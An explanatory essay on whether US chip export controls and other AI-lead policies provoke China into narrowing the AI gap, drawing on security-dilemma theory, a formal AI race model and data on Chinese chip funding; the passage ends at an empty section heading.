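# Does Pursuing an AI Lead Provoke Rivals and Shrink the Lead?

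## The claim, the policies and the terms

A lead-seeking policy in artificial intelligence (AI) is a measure by which a government tries to put or keep its country ahead of a rival, either by speeding up its own developers or by slowing the rival's. Most discussion of the subject concerns the rivalry between the United States and China, whose companies build almost all of the most capable AI models. The US government's main measure has been export controls, which forbid the sale of certain chips, chipmaking tools or services to China, or require a licence for it. Supporters want a lead for several reasons, including military power and safety. A country well ahead can hold back a new model to test and repair it, with less pressure to release it than if a rival were close behind. Critics reply with the provocation claim, which is that the controls spur China to make its own chips, get more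 out of the chips it has and keep more of its researchers at home, and so shrink both the lead and the time for caution.

### The dispute in its recent form

*2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026 by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, makes the fullest recent case for a lead. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months in model capabilities by 2028. To do so, Washington would have to stop chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' access to American chips in data centres abroad, and curb distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

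In response to the provocation claim, Anthropic says it finds "little evidence" that China's drive to make its own chips will challenge American and allied leadership. It points out that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years before the controls, and that Chinese chipmakers have still not caught up. It also rejects the idea that scarcity helps close the gap by making Chinese engineers more inventive. It argues that finding more efficient training methods takes many experiments, which require chips, so the side with more chips should find more of these methods. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to constrain, which is a reason to check its evidence but not to ignore its argument.

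The best-known opposing statement is *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, which the Washington think tank Brookings published in January 2025, soon after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released strong models that it said it had trained with a fraction of the usual computing power. The commentary argues that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese AI, because engineers who could not improve their models by buying more chips learned to train them cheaply. It adds that once China also makes its own advanced chips, it will have both advantages. The argument about cheap training depends on DeepSeek's account of its costs, which nobody had confirmed at the time.

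The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) added the argument that shutting Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, out of China speeds up the Chinese chip industry and takes away revenue that American firms would reinvest in their next products. The loss of revenue would narrow the gap even if China did nothing in response, so this objection to the controls does not depend on provocation.

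In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the improvement of its models, and he wants export controls kept while it does so. According to the reconstruction of this reasoning in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. The research firm places Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, on the other side of the debate. He argued that tighter controls would hasten China's independence and lose the chance to keep it reliant on American chips. When Washington tightened the rules again that month, Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* carried the same warning, with Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, as the likely winner.

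Brookings took DeepSeek as proof that export controls backfire, while in the same weeks Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the release made them even more important than before. A cheap and capable Chinese model cannot by itself settle whether controls backfire, because the answer depends on what Chinese companies would have built with more chips.

### Why computing power matters

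Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, as the model processes enormous amounts of data, and it occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers have found that larger training runs produce more capable models in a fairly regular way, a pattern they call scaling laws. Running the finished model, known as inference, also takes chips, so a company without enough of them may build a good model but be unable to serve everyone who wants it. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, which had to restrict access to its service after a popular release, presumably because it was short of chips.

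Talent, data and ideas matter too, but a government can do much less about them. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. Chip production has a few chokepoints. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Each machine costs more than $100 million. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stacked memory that Chinese firms struggle to produce in quantity.

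The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes the American controls, says they aim to limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to manufacture them. These two limits can have opposite effects on Huawei. A ban on buying Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers it might never have won, and the provocation claim is most plausible here. A ban on selling chipmaking tools limits how many chips Huawei can get made for those customers.

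Chinese developers can buy smuggled chips or rent time on chips in a third country. They can also reduce the number of chips they need by distilling an American model through many thousands of queries, or by building on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Beijing's preferred long-term answer is self-reliance, the policy of replacing foreign technology with domestic technology.

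### American measures since 2019

- 2019: The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, its list of named foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. The Dutch government, under American pressure, also blocked the sale of an ASML extreme-ultraviolet machine to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.
- 7 October 2022: New rules restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the tools to make them. Japan and the Netherlands followed with similar limits on tools.
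- 17 October 2023: The department widened the rules to weaker chips and more tools. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, it replaced a test based on how fast chips exchange data with one based on performance density, roughly the computing power packed into a given area of chip. It also extended licensing to 43 countries, to stop resale through third parties.
- December 2024: A further round brought HBM under control and added more chipmaking tools.
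- April 2025: Washington required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the earlier rules. In practice this was a ban, and Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion hit. The administration relented that summer.
- December 2025: President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the terms of the rule that followed in January 2026, among them a 25% tariff and a cap on sales to China at half the volume sold to US customers.
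- 16 November 2026: The department issued a rule on remote access, meaning the renting of computing power in someone else's data centre. It took effect three days later.

The remote-access rule closed a gap that had been open for years. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that under the 2023 rules, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips but could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. Now anyone supplying chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Shipments to five countries, four of them in Southeast Asia, also need licences.

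This history makes the controls hard to judge. Until November 2026 they were porous, so a Chinese lab that kept pace may have done so on American chips. If it did, the small gap is evidence of weak enforcement and can be explained without provocation. Washington has tightened the controls but also loosened them, partly because officials came to believe the critics. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials apparently concluded that H200 sales could slow China's push for chip independence while newer Nvidia chips stayed out of reach.

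### From a policy to a loss of safety

The provocation claim is really a chain of five steps:

1. A government adopts a lead-seeking policy.
2. The rival feels threatened, or loses access to something it needs.
3. The rival's effort rises: more money, more people, more political attention.
4. The gap, meaning how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, ends up narrower than it would have been without the policy.
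5. The leader has less time to spend on safety.

People who argue about the claim often prove one step and assume the rest. Beijing's objections are easy to show. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported the commerce ministry's hostile response when Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking tools, and in November the ministry said it firmly opposed the remote-access rule. But a government that wants the chips would protest whether or not it felt threatened, so the protests are weak evidence of fear.

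Fear matters most to those who see the pursuit of an AI lead as a security dilemma, where steps one state takes for its own security make another feel less secure and respond in kind. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, challenges Amodei on how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage he wants. Losing access to technology can prompt a response even without fear, since a company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips will look for others even if nobody in Beijing feels threatened.

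Sources disagree on whether the controls raised China's effort. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes China's response to the controls as a "whole-of-nation" drive for independence from Western chip technology, modelled on Huawei's recovery after 2019. FDD, a think tank that favours the controls, argues in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) that Xi Jinping's doctrine of technological self-reliance predates the chip rules and did not result from them. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* adds that Beijing wants both American chips and a domestic industry, so keeping it supplied would not make it give up on building its own. But Beijing could have held the same goal since before 2019 and still spent far more on it afterwards.

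Export controls provoke a rival to work harder but also restrict its access to chips, so even a large rise in effort can fail to narrow the gap. In an article of 30 November 2026 in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, one analyst expected a long halt in H200 shipments to speed the move to domestic chips, and another expected the performance gap with American models to "persist for quite some time". Both forecasts could be right. A critic made a similar argument in The Cipher Brief, that the controls "bought time" for the United States but also produced a parallel Chinese industry that does not depend on the West.

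The last step depends on the safety margin, the part of the gap that the leader could use for caution without being overtaken. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it for alignment (making systems reliably do what their makers intend). On most estimates, the whole American lead is now about half a year.

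A lead measured in months does not translate exactly into the same number of months of caution. The United States may be able to slow down for longer than its lead suggests, because Chinese labs learn from American releases and would have less to learn from if those releases slowed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes for this reason that the United States could slow down alone and probably keep its lead. It may also choose not to use its lead for caution. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and someone who believes that would value the lead for its own sake and see no reason to give up any of it for testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei concedes a further difficulty, which is that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

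### The gap nobody can observe

A shrinking gap would not prove the provocation claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese models trailed by 12 months when the controls began and trail by seven now. If they would have trailed by three without the controls, the controls made today's gap four months wider, even though the gap has shrunk since they began. If they would have trailed by ten, the controls made today's gap three months narrower. Three and ten months are possible values of the counterfactual gap, which is the gap that would exist without the policy. Researchers can estimate this gap but cannot measure it.

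An AI Frontiers essay argues that if the 2019 sale had not been blocked, SMIC would probably have bought many extreme-ultraviolet machines, Beijing would have backed it with more public money, and it would likely have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. Instead China remained a marginal producer. But the essay concludes that the chip controls had "not seriously slowed" improvements in the quality of China's AI models, because American and Chinese models had similar benchmark scores. Those scores show the actual gap, but they don't rule out that Chinese labs with free access to Nvidia's chips would have been level by 2025, or ahead.

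ChinaTalk puts the observed gap between Chinese and American models at six to seven months, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese labs could not closely follow American ones. The larger figure draws on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which calculated that the roughly 16-fold compute advantage of leading American labs should yield a lead of about 13 months, and estimated that distillation closes half of it. This counterfactual concerns copying and does not estimate what China would do without export controls, but it suggests that something other than provocation explains much of China's closeness.

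Rhodium Group's projections come nearer to the question. They give the ratio of the compute installed in the United States to the compute available to Chinese firms, under two American policies and two speeds of growth in China's own chip production. For 2030 the estimates are:

| American policy | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Washington trades access for other concessions | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
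| Washington tightens the controls and enforces them | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Tighter controls leave a larger gap in compute whether Chinese production grows quickly or slowly. But someone who thinks controls provoke China would expect fast growth under tight controls and slow growth under open trade, and the ratio is 5 to 1 in both of those cases. So even if the controls caused all of China's extra growth, the gap in 2030 would be the same as under trade. Before then, the controls would have kept it larger, since Rhodium Group expects 12 to 1 in 2027 under strict enforcement and a peak of 7 to 1 under trade. The controls would narrow the gap by 2030 only if they raised Chinese output beyond the firm's optimistic case. These are ratios of compute, and a given ratio may correspond to more or fewer months between models.

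When the gap is measured may therefore matter as much as the policy. For the International Center for Law & Economics, the whole judgement depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives within two or three years, the controls constrain China during the period that matters. If it takes a decade or more, China may reach self-sufficiency in chips first, and the controls will have sped that up. Two people could agree on every fact about Huawei and still disagree about whether the policy backfired, because one expects powerful AI by 2028 and the other expects it in the 2040s.

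## Security-dilemma theory and models of a technology race

The counterfactual gap depends on how much effort China would have put into AI if the United States had not pursued a lead. Since the 1950s, scholars of international relations have studied a similar question about weapons, namely when one state's arming leads its rival to arm too. Their answers bear on whether American policy raised China's effort. A smaller set of mathematical models covers the next stage, in which developers know how far apart they are and must decide how cautious to be given that gap.

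### Why protecting oneself can alarm a rival

The standard account of the security dilemma is Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Jervis observed that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, whereas a householder can bar the windows without alarming the neighbors. One of his examples is the British navy before the First World War. Britain depended on imports and needed a fleet that could keep the sea lanes open. It considered this fleet defensive, since no naval victory would bring British forces closer to Berlin. But the Germans knew that a fleet strong enough to protect Britain's imports could also seize their colonies and stop their trade.

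American control over the supply of AI chips partly resembles that fleet. Washington may want only to keep its edge in a technology with military uses, but the same control lets it disrupt any Chinese company that depends on those chips. Even a Chinese government that wanted only its own security would have a reason to build a domestic supply.

States that would all prefer restraint may still fail to achieve it, because each fears what will happen if it holds back and others do not. Jervis argues that a state that can survive being cheated has less to fear, since it has time to wait and see. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought their country's margin was large enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain. People who argue about AI are similarly divided over whether the United States could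 recover from a period in which Chinese models were better.

For Jervis, the dilemma is at its worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell a defensive step from an offensive one. He combines the two conditions into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive steps look like offensive ones** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | A milder dilemma: both sides can be fairly secure at once |
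| **Defensive steps look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; an aggressor's weapons give warning | Doubly stable |

The balance between attack and defence also determines whether an arms race dies out. For example, using invented numbers, if defence is so strong that a state can offset any increase in its rival's forces with one half as large, an increase of 100 leads the rival to add 50, the first state then adds 25, and the increases soon become negligible. If attack is so strong that offsetting 100 takes 120, each increase is larger than the last and the race continues until one state runs out of money.

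AI seems to belong in the top row of the table. The same chips can train a model to design drugs or to break into computer networks, and a government that promises to use its data centres only for defence has no simple way to prove that it is keeping the promise. It is less clear which column applies. Charles Glaser, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued in GW Research (2011) that the width of the Pacific and the deterrent power of nuclear weapons give both the United States and China a large defensive advantage. He considered Taiwan the most dangerous point between them. His argument would put the two countries in the right-hand column. An AI lead would move them to the left-hand column if it allowed the leader to disable the other's defences or its nuclear forces.

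If AI can decide a conflict, a decisive lead is worth a great deal to the United States, but it also gives China good reason to be afraid. If AI is mostly a commercial technology, China has less to fear and the United States has less to gain. Jervis anticipated part of this problem when he warned that a state does not end the security dilemma by making itself invulnerable through superior strength. Its safety gives it a base from which to exploit other states, so they grow apprehensive and acquire more arms.

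Later theorists have questioned how far the scheme holds. *The Offense Defense Balance and the Costs of Anarchy* (2024) contains a formal model by Trager in which, under certain conditions, a greater advantage for attack leads to better outcomes. So even if AI favours the attacker, competition over it will not necessarily be more dangerous.

### Rivals that seek security and rivals that want more

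Glaser's main addition to Jervis is the distinction between security seekers, which want to protect what they have, and greedy states, which want to change the status quo for reasons other than safety. He uses "greedy" deliberately, noting in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that terms such as "expansionist" blur the two motives, since a frightened state may also expand.

The right policy depends on whether a rival is seeking security or is greedy. Glaser argued in 2015 that if the United States believes China is probably driven by concern for its own security, it can adopt cooperative policies that show U.S. motives to be benign, but if it believes China is greedy, it should compete harder. Pressure gives a security seeker a new reason to compete, while it takes resources away from a greedy state that would have competed anyway.

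Chip controls fit this distinction only roughly, because they deny chips to both kinds of rival. The distinction helps predict how much extra effort the controls will provoke, and that effort has to be weighed against the chips they take away.

A state that is not greedy can also race regardless of American policy. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always under the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. If he is right, insecurity would have led China to pursue AI and its own chips even if Washington had shown restraint, and restraint would have gained the United States little. The counterfactual gap therefore depends less on why China competes than on whether its effort rises and falls with what the United States does.

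Many real states are both insecure and greedy. In *Fear Factor* (Foreign Affairs, 2024), Glaser describes such "mixed" states as especially hard to manage, because they may see restraint as an opportunity and pressure as a threat. He suggests that Russia may be one. On that reading, Russia had ambitions in Ukraine before NATO moved towards including it, and the prospect of Ukrainian membership then also made Russia feel less secure. NATO's slow approach raised the possibility of membership without granting it, which may have alarmed Russia without deterring it.

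Chip controls could fail in a similar way. Controls as porous and changeable as those before November 2026 could persuade Beijing that American supply was unreliable while leaving Chinese labs with much of the compute they needed. Critics who say the controls provoked China and supporters who say nobody properly tried them could therefore both be right.

Glaser also describes how frightened states come to look greedy. When the Obama administration moved forces to East Asia, China thought American strength there was already sufficient for its stated purposes, so it saw the move as hostile. This can happen even when both sides are rational, because a greedy state would also build more than it seemed to need. American models are already ahead, so Beijing could read Anthropic's call for a longer lead in the same way.

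The closest historical parallel to the provocation claim is probably the American decision to put several separately aimed warheads on each nuclear missile. The United States intensified the arms race with this technology in the 1970s, and the Soviet Union deployed it too. American land-based missiles then became more vulnerable, and Glaser judges that both countries would have been safer if neither had deployed it. He counts this among three large arms races that left the states that chose them less secure, along with Germany's naval race against Britain and Japan's against the United States.

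Glaser (2004) argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* that a state should arm when its circumstances require a build-up, even if arming might provoke a war, and that the danger comes from build-ups poorly matched to those circumstances. So even if US controls provoked China, that alone would not show that the United States was wrong to impose them.

### Facts that would show which kind of rival China is

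If China's spending on chips and AI was already climbing before 2019 and kept to the same path afterwards, it would probably have raced without American controls. A sharp rise after each round of controls would suggest a response. But other events coincided with the controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the rules of October 2022, so a government might have spent more on AI that winter because of ChatGPT rather than the rules. Chip manufacturing gives a clearer test than AI research, since ChatGPT had less to do with, for example, subsidies for Chinese lithography machines.

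A second kind of evidence is how Beijing responded when Washington relented. Jervis describes an insecure state that arms heavily and looks like an aggressor, but "if conciliated will reduce its arms, and if confronted will reply in kind". If Beijing cut its support for domestic chips when Nvidia's became available again, that would be strong evidence that US pressure was driving the support. Continued support would be weaker evidence that it was not, because leaders cannot bind their successors, as Jervis points out, and a cautious Chinese planner would not let an industry depend on a licence that the next administration could revoke.

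Knowing where the extra effort goes would also help. A state that wants only to escape American pressure should concentrate on the things Washington can cut off, such as chips, memory and manufacturing tools. If it spends just as urgently on overtaking American models or on fields that no controls cover, it probably has larger ambitions. Plans and speeches that officials wrote for a domestic audience are better evidence of its motives than protests addressed to Washington.

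The absence of reassuring gestures from Beijing would prove little about its motives. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive weapons are distinct and neither has the advantage. Compute does not divide into offensive and defensive kinds. China could show that it wants only security by limiting its data centres, but that would mean giving up military and commercial capacity, and the United States would face the same loss if it tried to reassure China.

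Theorists disagree about whether a security dilemma exists even over Taiwan, the best-studied part of the rivalry. Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024), in *Scared Strait*, deny that China, the United States and Taiwan are caught in one. They were replying to three scholars who had urged Washington and Taipei to do more to reassure Beijing. Scholars have argued about Taiwan for decades, so they are unlikely to settle the question for chips quickly.

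### A model of leads and caution

Jervis and Glaser explain why a rival might speed up, but not how much caution a lead of a given size allows. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, addresses that question with a simple game in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

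A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the game under three assumptions about what the teams know. The one closest to the argument over leads is the public case, in which everyone knows everyone's capability. Suppose there are two teams and the leader is ahead by D. The leader picks a safety level s, and the follower has two options:

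1. It can overtake. To do so it must make up the difference D by cutting its own precautions to just below s − D. It then wins, and its expected payoff is about s − D.
2. It can concede. The leader's AI then succeeds with probability s, and the follower gets 1 − e if it does, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e).

The follower will overtake if s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level up to D/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake, and can be completely safe once D is as large as e. Armstrong and colleagues state this formula and explain that, at a safety level of D/e, the follower's gain from winning does not make up for the extra risk. The derivation here follows from their payoffs.

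With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether it overtakes or concedes, so it has nothing to gain by overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the follower would race, because it would expect 0.3 from overtaking and only 0.25 from conceding.

Now suppose that the leader's government adopts a policy that widens the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and also makes the follower more hostile. The result depends on how much more hostile:

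| Enmity after the policy | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.3 | Compared with 0.4 before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (unchanged) | 0.6 | Safer |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | Safer |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | The same |
| 1 | 0.3 | Less safe |

In the last row, the lead has grown by half but enmity has doubled. The leader takes fewer precautions because the follower now hates losing so much that it would accept almost any risk to win. In general, a wider lead makes the leader more cautious only if enmity rises by a smaller proportion than the lead does.

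In the model, however, e cannot exceed 1, so the leader's safety never falls below its lead, D. Even a follower that abandons every precaution cannot pass a leader whose safety is no higher than its lead. In the example, a policy that widened the lead to 0.4 or more could not have made the leader less safe than before, however much it increased the rival's enmity. Hostility is most likely to outweigh the benefit when a policy adds only a little to the lead.

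China could also respond by working harder, which would reduce the lead. If a policy meant to widen the lead instead shrank it from 0.2 to 0.15, safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.3 with no change in enmity. Critics of chip controls usually have this in mind when they point to Huawei or DeepSeek. China's enmity and its effort can rise together or separately, and evidence that one has risen is not evidence that the other has. Both teams have the same enmity in the paper, but this calculation uses only the follower's, so the relevant attitude is Beijing's towards an American victory.

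A model like this can show that an effect is possible, but not how large it is. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random and hold enmity fixed, so their model does not include export controls, and the example above changes both numbers by hand. Nobody has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody knows how to convert a six-month lead into a value of D. The example refutes the claim that a wider lead always makes the leader safer, but it cannot show that the 2022 controls made anyone less safe.

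### Information and the number of competitors

Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised by the effect of information. Using their formulas, one can work out the overall chance of disaster for two teams whose capabilities each fall somewhere between 0 and 1:

| What the teams know | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own | 0% | 50% |
| Each team knows only its own | 56% | 67% |
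| Everybody knows everybody's | 42% | 67% |

At both levels of enmity, the teams are safest when none knows any team's capabilities, including its own. According to the paper's abstract, danger increases as the teams know more, but when enmity is 0.5, the paper's results show that the teams are safer when all capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own.

These figures are averages over all possible leads, and the result is different for a leader that is far ahead. With enmity at 1, teams that know nothing choose a safety level of 0.5 whatever the real gap between them, while a leader in the public case chooses a level equal to its lead. Public knowledge therefore makes a leader more careful if it is more than 0.5 ahead and less careful if its lead is smaller. American and Chinese developers publish benchmark scores and study each other's releases, so they are probably closer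 to the public case than to the case where teams know nothing. If the lead is only about half a year, that openness may make the leader less careful.

More competitors also make the race more dangerous when capabilities are public. With enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. The leader's safety level depends on its distance from the second-ranked team, and with more teams, one is likely to be close behind. If the leading American company's closest competitor is another American company, a wider lead over China does not change the leader's safety level.

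How much a team gains by cutting corners also matters. Armstrong and colleagues represent this by the range of capabilities. When the range is wider, skill counts for more and a weaker team can make up less by being reckless. Doubling the range in the two-team public case, with enmity at 0.5, cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%. So a close rival puts much less pressure on an AI company to skip safety tests if skipping them saves a few weeks of a year-long project than if it saves half the year.

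Their advice is to reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects, which is close to the opposite of export controls. But they did not compare this with a policy of widening the lead, because luck determines the lead in their model. Sharing technology would also tend to shrink D, so by the same formula it makes the leader safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces D.

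Another limit of the model, which favours seeking a lead, is its assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. A second team that arrives a month later with a reckless system does no harm in the model, but in reality it might do a great deal. A careful leader protects everyone only if its own system can prevent or contain what the follower builds, or if it uses its lead to persuade the follower to be careful too. Otherwise, the lead only delays the danger until the follower finishes its own system.

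### When the follower can sabotage the leader

A follower that cannot catch up may try to stop the leader. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher describe a world in which countries hold back AI development by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, because each fears that a rival's breakthrough would give that rival a decisive military advantage. They compare this to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and whose name recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

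The threat works only under demanding conditions. Each country must be able to see its rivals' progress and interfere with it. Security at the AI projects must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the technology but weak enough for foreign governments to get in. Barnett and Scher think visibility and the ability to sabotage are both probably high at present, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

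Adding sabotage to the race model makes a large lead look less secure. In the example with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the follower expects a payoff of zero whether it overtakes or concedes. Any sabotage that gave it a better payoff, even by only delaying the leader, would be preferable. The hostility that leads a follower to take risks with its own AI could therefore also lead it to attack the leader's data centres, and unlike taking risks to catch up, sabotage does not become harder as the lead grows.

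Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both in this world and in one where the US government races for control of AI, and as medium if governments largely leave development to companies. These ratings are their own judgements, not the output of a model. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants an internationally coordinated halt to dangerous AI development, and they rate that option as the safest. They list the need to keep the lead among the difficulties of a government-led race, and ask how anyone would measure that lead.

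### What has to be true for a lead to protect

A lead is most likely to provide protection if the rival's effort does not depend much on American policy, either because the rival is greedy or because, as Rosato argues, all great powers compete. In that case, the controls take away chips without provoking much extra effort. The leader must also be willing to use its lead to improve safety. In the model it always is, because it understands the risk and considers a disaster the worst outcome, but real governments and companies may not be. Finally, the policy must slow whichever team is actually in second place.

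A leader is most likely to provoke a rival that seeks security and cannot tell whether the leader seeks it too. Provocation also requires AI to be important enough to frighten a government and the controls to be weak enough that the rival can make up for them with extra effort.

The effect of widening the lead also depends on how hostile the rivals are to begin with. If Beijing already regards an American victory in AI as a catastrophe, e is close to 1 and can hardly rise, so almost any widening of the lead makes the leader safer. If relations are still moderately good, e has further to rise, and a small gain in the lead may not be worth the added hostility. Someone who thinks the relationship is beyond repair therefore has a consistent reason to favour tighter controls, while someone who thinks it can be mended has reason to worry about them.

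## What Chinese policy documents and executives' statements show about motive

Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before Washington restricted sales of advanced AI chips, so the controls cannot have caused the fund. Supporters of the controls rely heavily on this point. The dates show that China's drive for self-reliance existed before the controls, but not how large it would have grown without them, how urgently officials would have pursued it, or whether private companies, most of which were content to buy from Nvidia, would have joined in.

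### Plans and funds before and after the controls

Most of the sums below come from *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study by MERICS, a Berlin institute that specialises in China. American measures are in italics.

| Date | Measure | Sum or stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | National chip fund, first phase | 139 billion yuan |
| 2015 | Made in China 2025 | Better chip design and packaging, and breakthroughs in core chips |
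| 2017 | First national AI strategy | World leadership in AI by 2030 |
| *2019* | *Huawei goes on the Entity List* | |
| 2019 | Chip fund, second phase | 204 billion yuan |
| *October 2022* | *Controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools* | |
| 2024 | Chip fund, third phase | 340 billion yuan |
| January 2025 | AI investment fund | 60 billion yuan |
| April 2025 | Xi Jinping's speech to the Politburo on AI | "Independent and controllable" hardware and software |
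| November 2025 | Rule for data centres built with state money | Domestic AI chips only |
| March 2026 | Five-year plan for 2026–30 | "Extraordinary measures" on chips |

Reuters reported the data-centre rule on the word of unnamed sources.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies makes the fullest version of the timing argument. It points to the 2014 fund and to the chip targets in Beijing's industrial plans from 2015 on, and concludes that the controls did not start the drive and made its goals harder to reach. It quotes three documents as evidence. Made in China 2025 called for chips that mattered to national security. The five-year plan for 2016–20 listed chips among new areas of growth, next to 5G and wearable devices. The plan for 2021–25 named design tools, key equipment and high-purity materials, which a country needs if foreigners stop selling to it.

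Officials wrote the last of these plans after Washington put Huawei on the Entity List, so it isn't evidence of what China wanted before American pressure began. The plans' shift in focus from wearable devices to high-purity materials suggests the pressure made China's aim more specific, although FDD chose short extracts and the full plans may differ less than the extracts do. FDD's narrower point, that the controls did not create the drive, still holds.

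Kyle Chan, a China scholar at Brookings, accepts that point but still thinks the controls mattered. In April 2026 he told a US House committee that China's efforts go back decades. The country's two largest chip manufacturers, Hua Hong and SMIC, date from the 1990s and 2000, and in 2014 Beijing set out to lead every major part of the industry by 2030. But Chan said American actions twice "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear" (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026), first when the Trump administration cut Huawei off from its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, and blocked the sale of ASML's most advanced machines, and again when the Biden administration imposed the rules of 2022 and 2023. Chan wants to keep controls on the most advanced chips, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate how far they backfired.

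The chip fund gives a rough measure of how much the effort grew. Its second phase was 47% larger than the first, and its third was 67% larger than the second. If the third phase had also grown by 47%, it would have come to about 300 billion yuan, so it exceeded the earlier trend by about 40 billion yuan, or some $5.5 billion. This estimate is crude because the trend rests on only two phases and chip factories cost more with each generation. The second phase also began in the year Washington added Huawei to the Entity List, so it may already include a response to US restrictions, in which case the true excess is larger.

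The fund is only part of the money. The Cipher Brief cites an estimate by the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, of well over $150 billion in Chinese state support between 2014 and 2030. That total doesn't show how much of the support falls before the controls and how much after. The Cipher Brief also reports that Chinese investment in chips dipped slightly in early 2025, while spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53%. Washington had restricted that equipment, and the excitement over ChatGPT gave Beijing no special reason to favour equipment over new factories. The shift is therefore better evidence of a response to the controls than the total is, though it covers only a few months.

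Official urgency also does not always determine how the money is spent. Beijing designed the fund's second phase to repair weak links in the supply chain, but according to MERICS, much of the money went to chip factories, as in the first phase. The fund also invested in Tsinghua Unigroup, a chipmaker that later collapsed.

### The turn to self-reliance in AI

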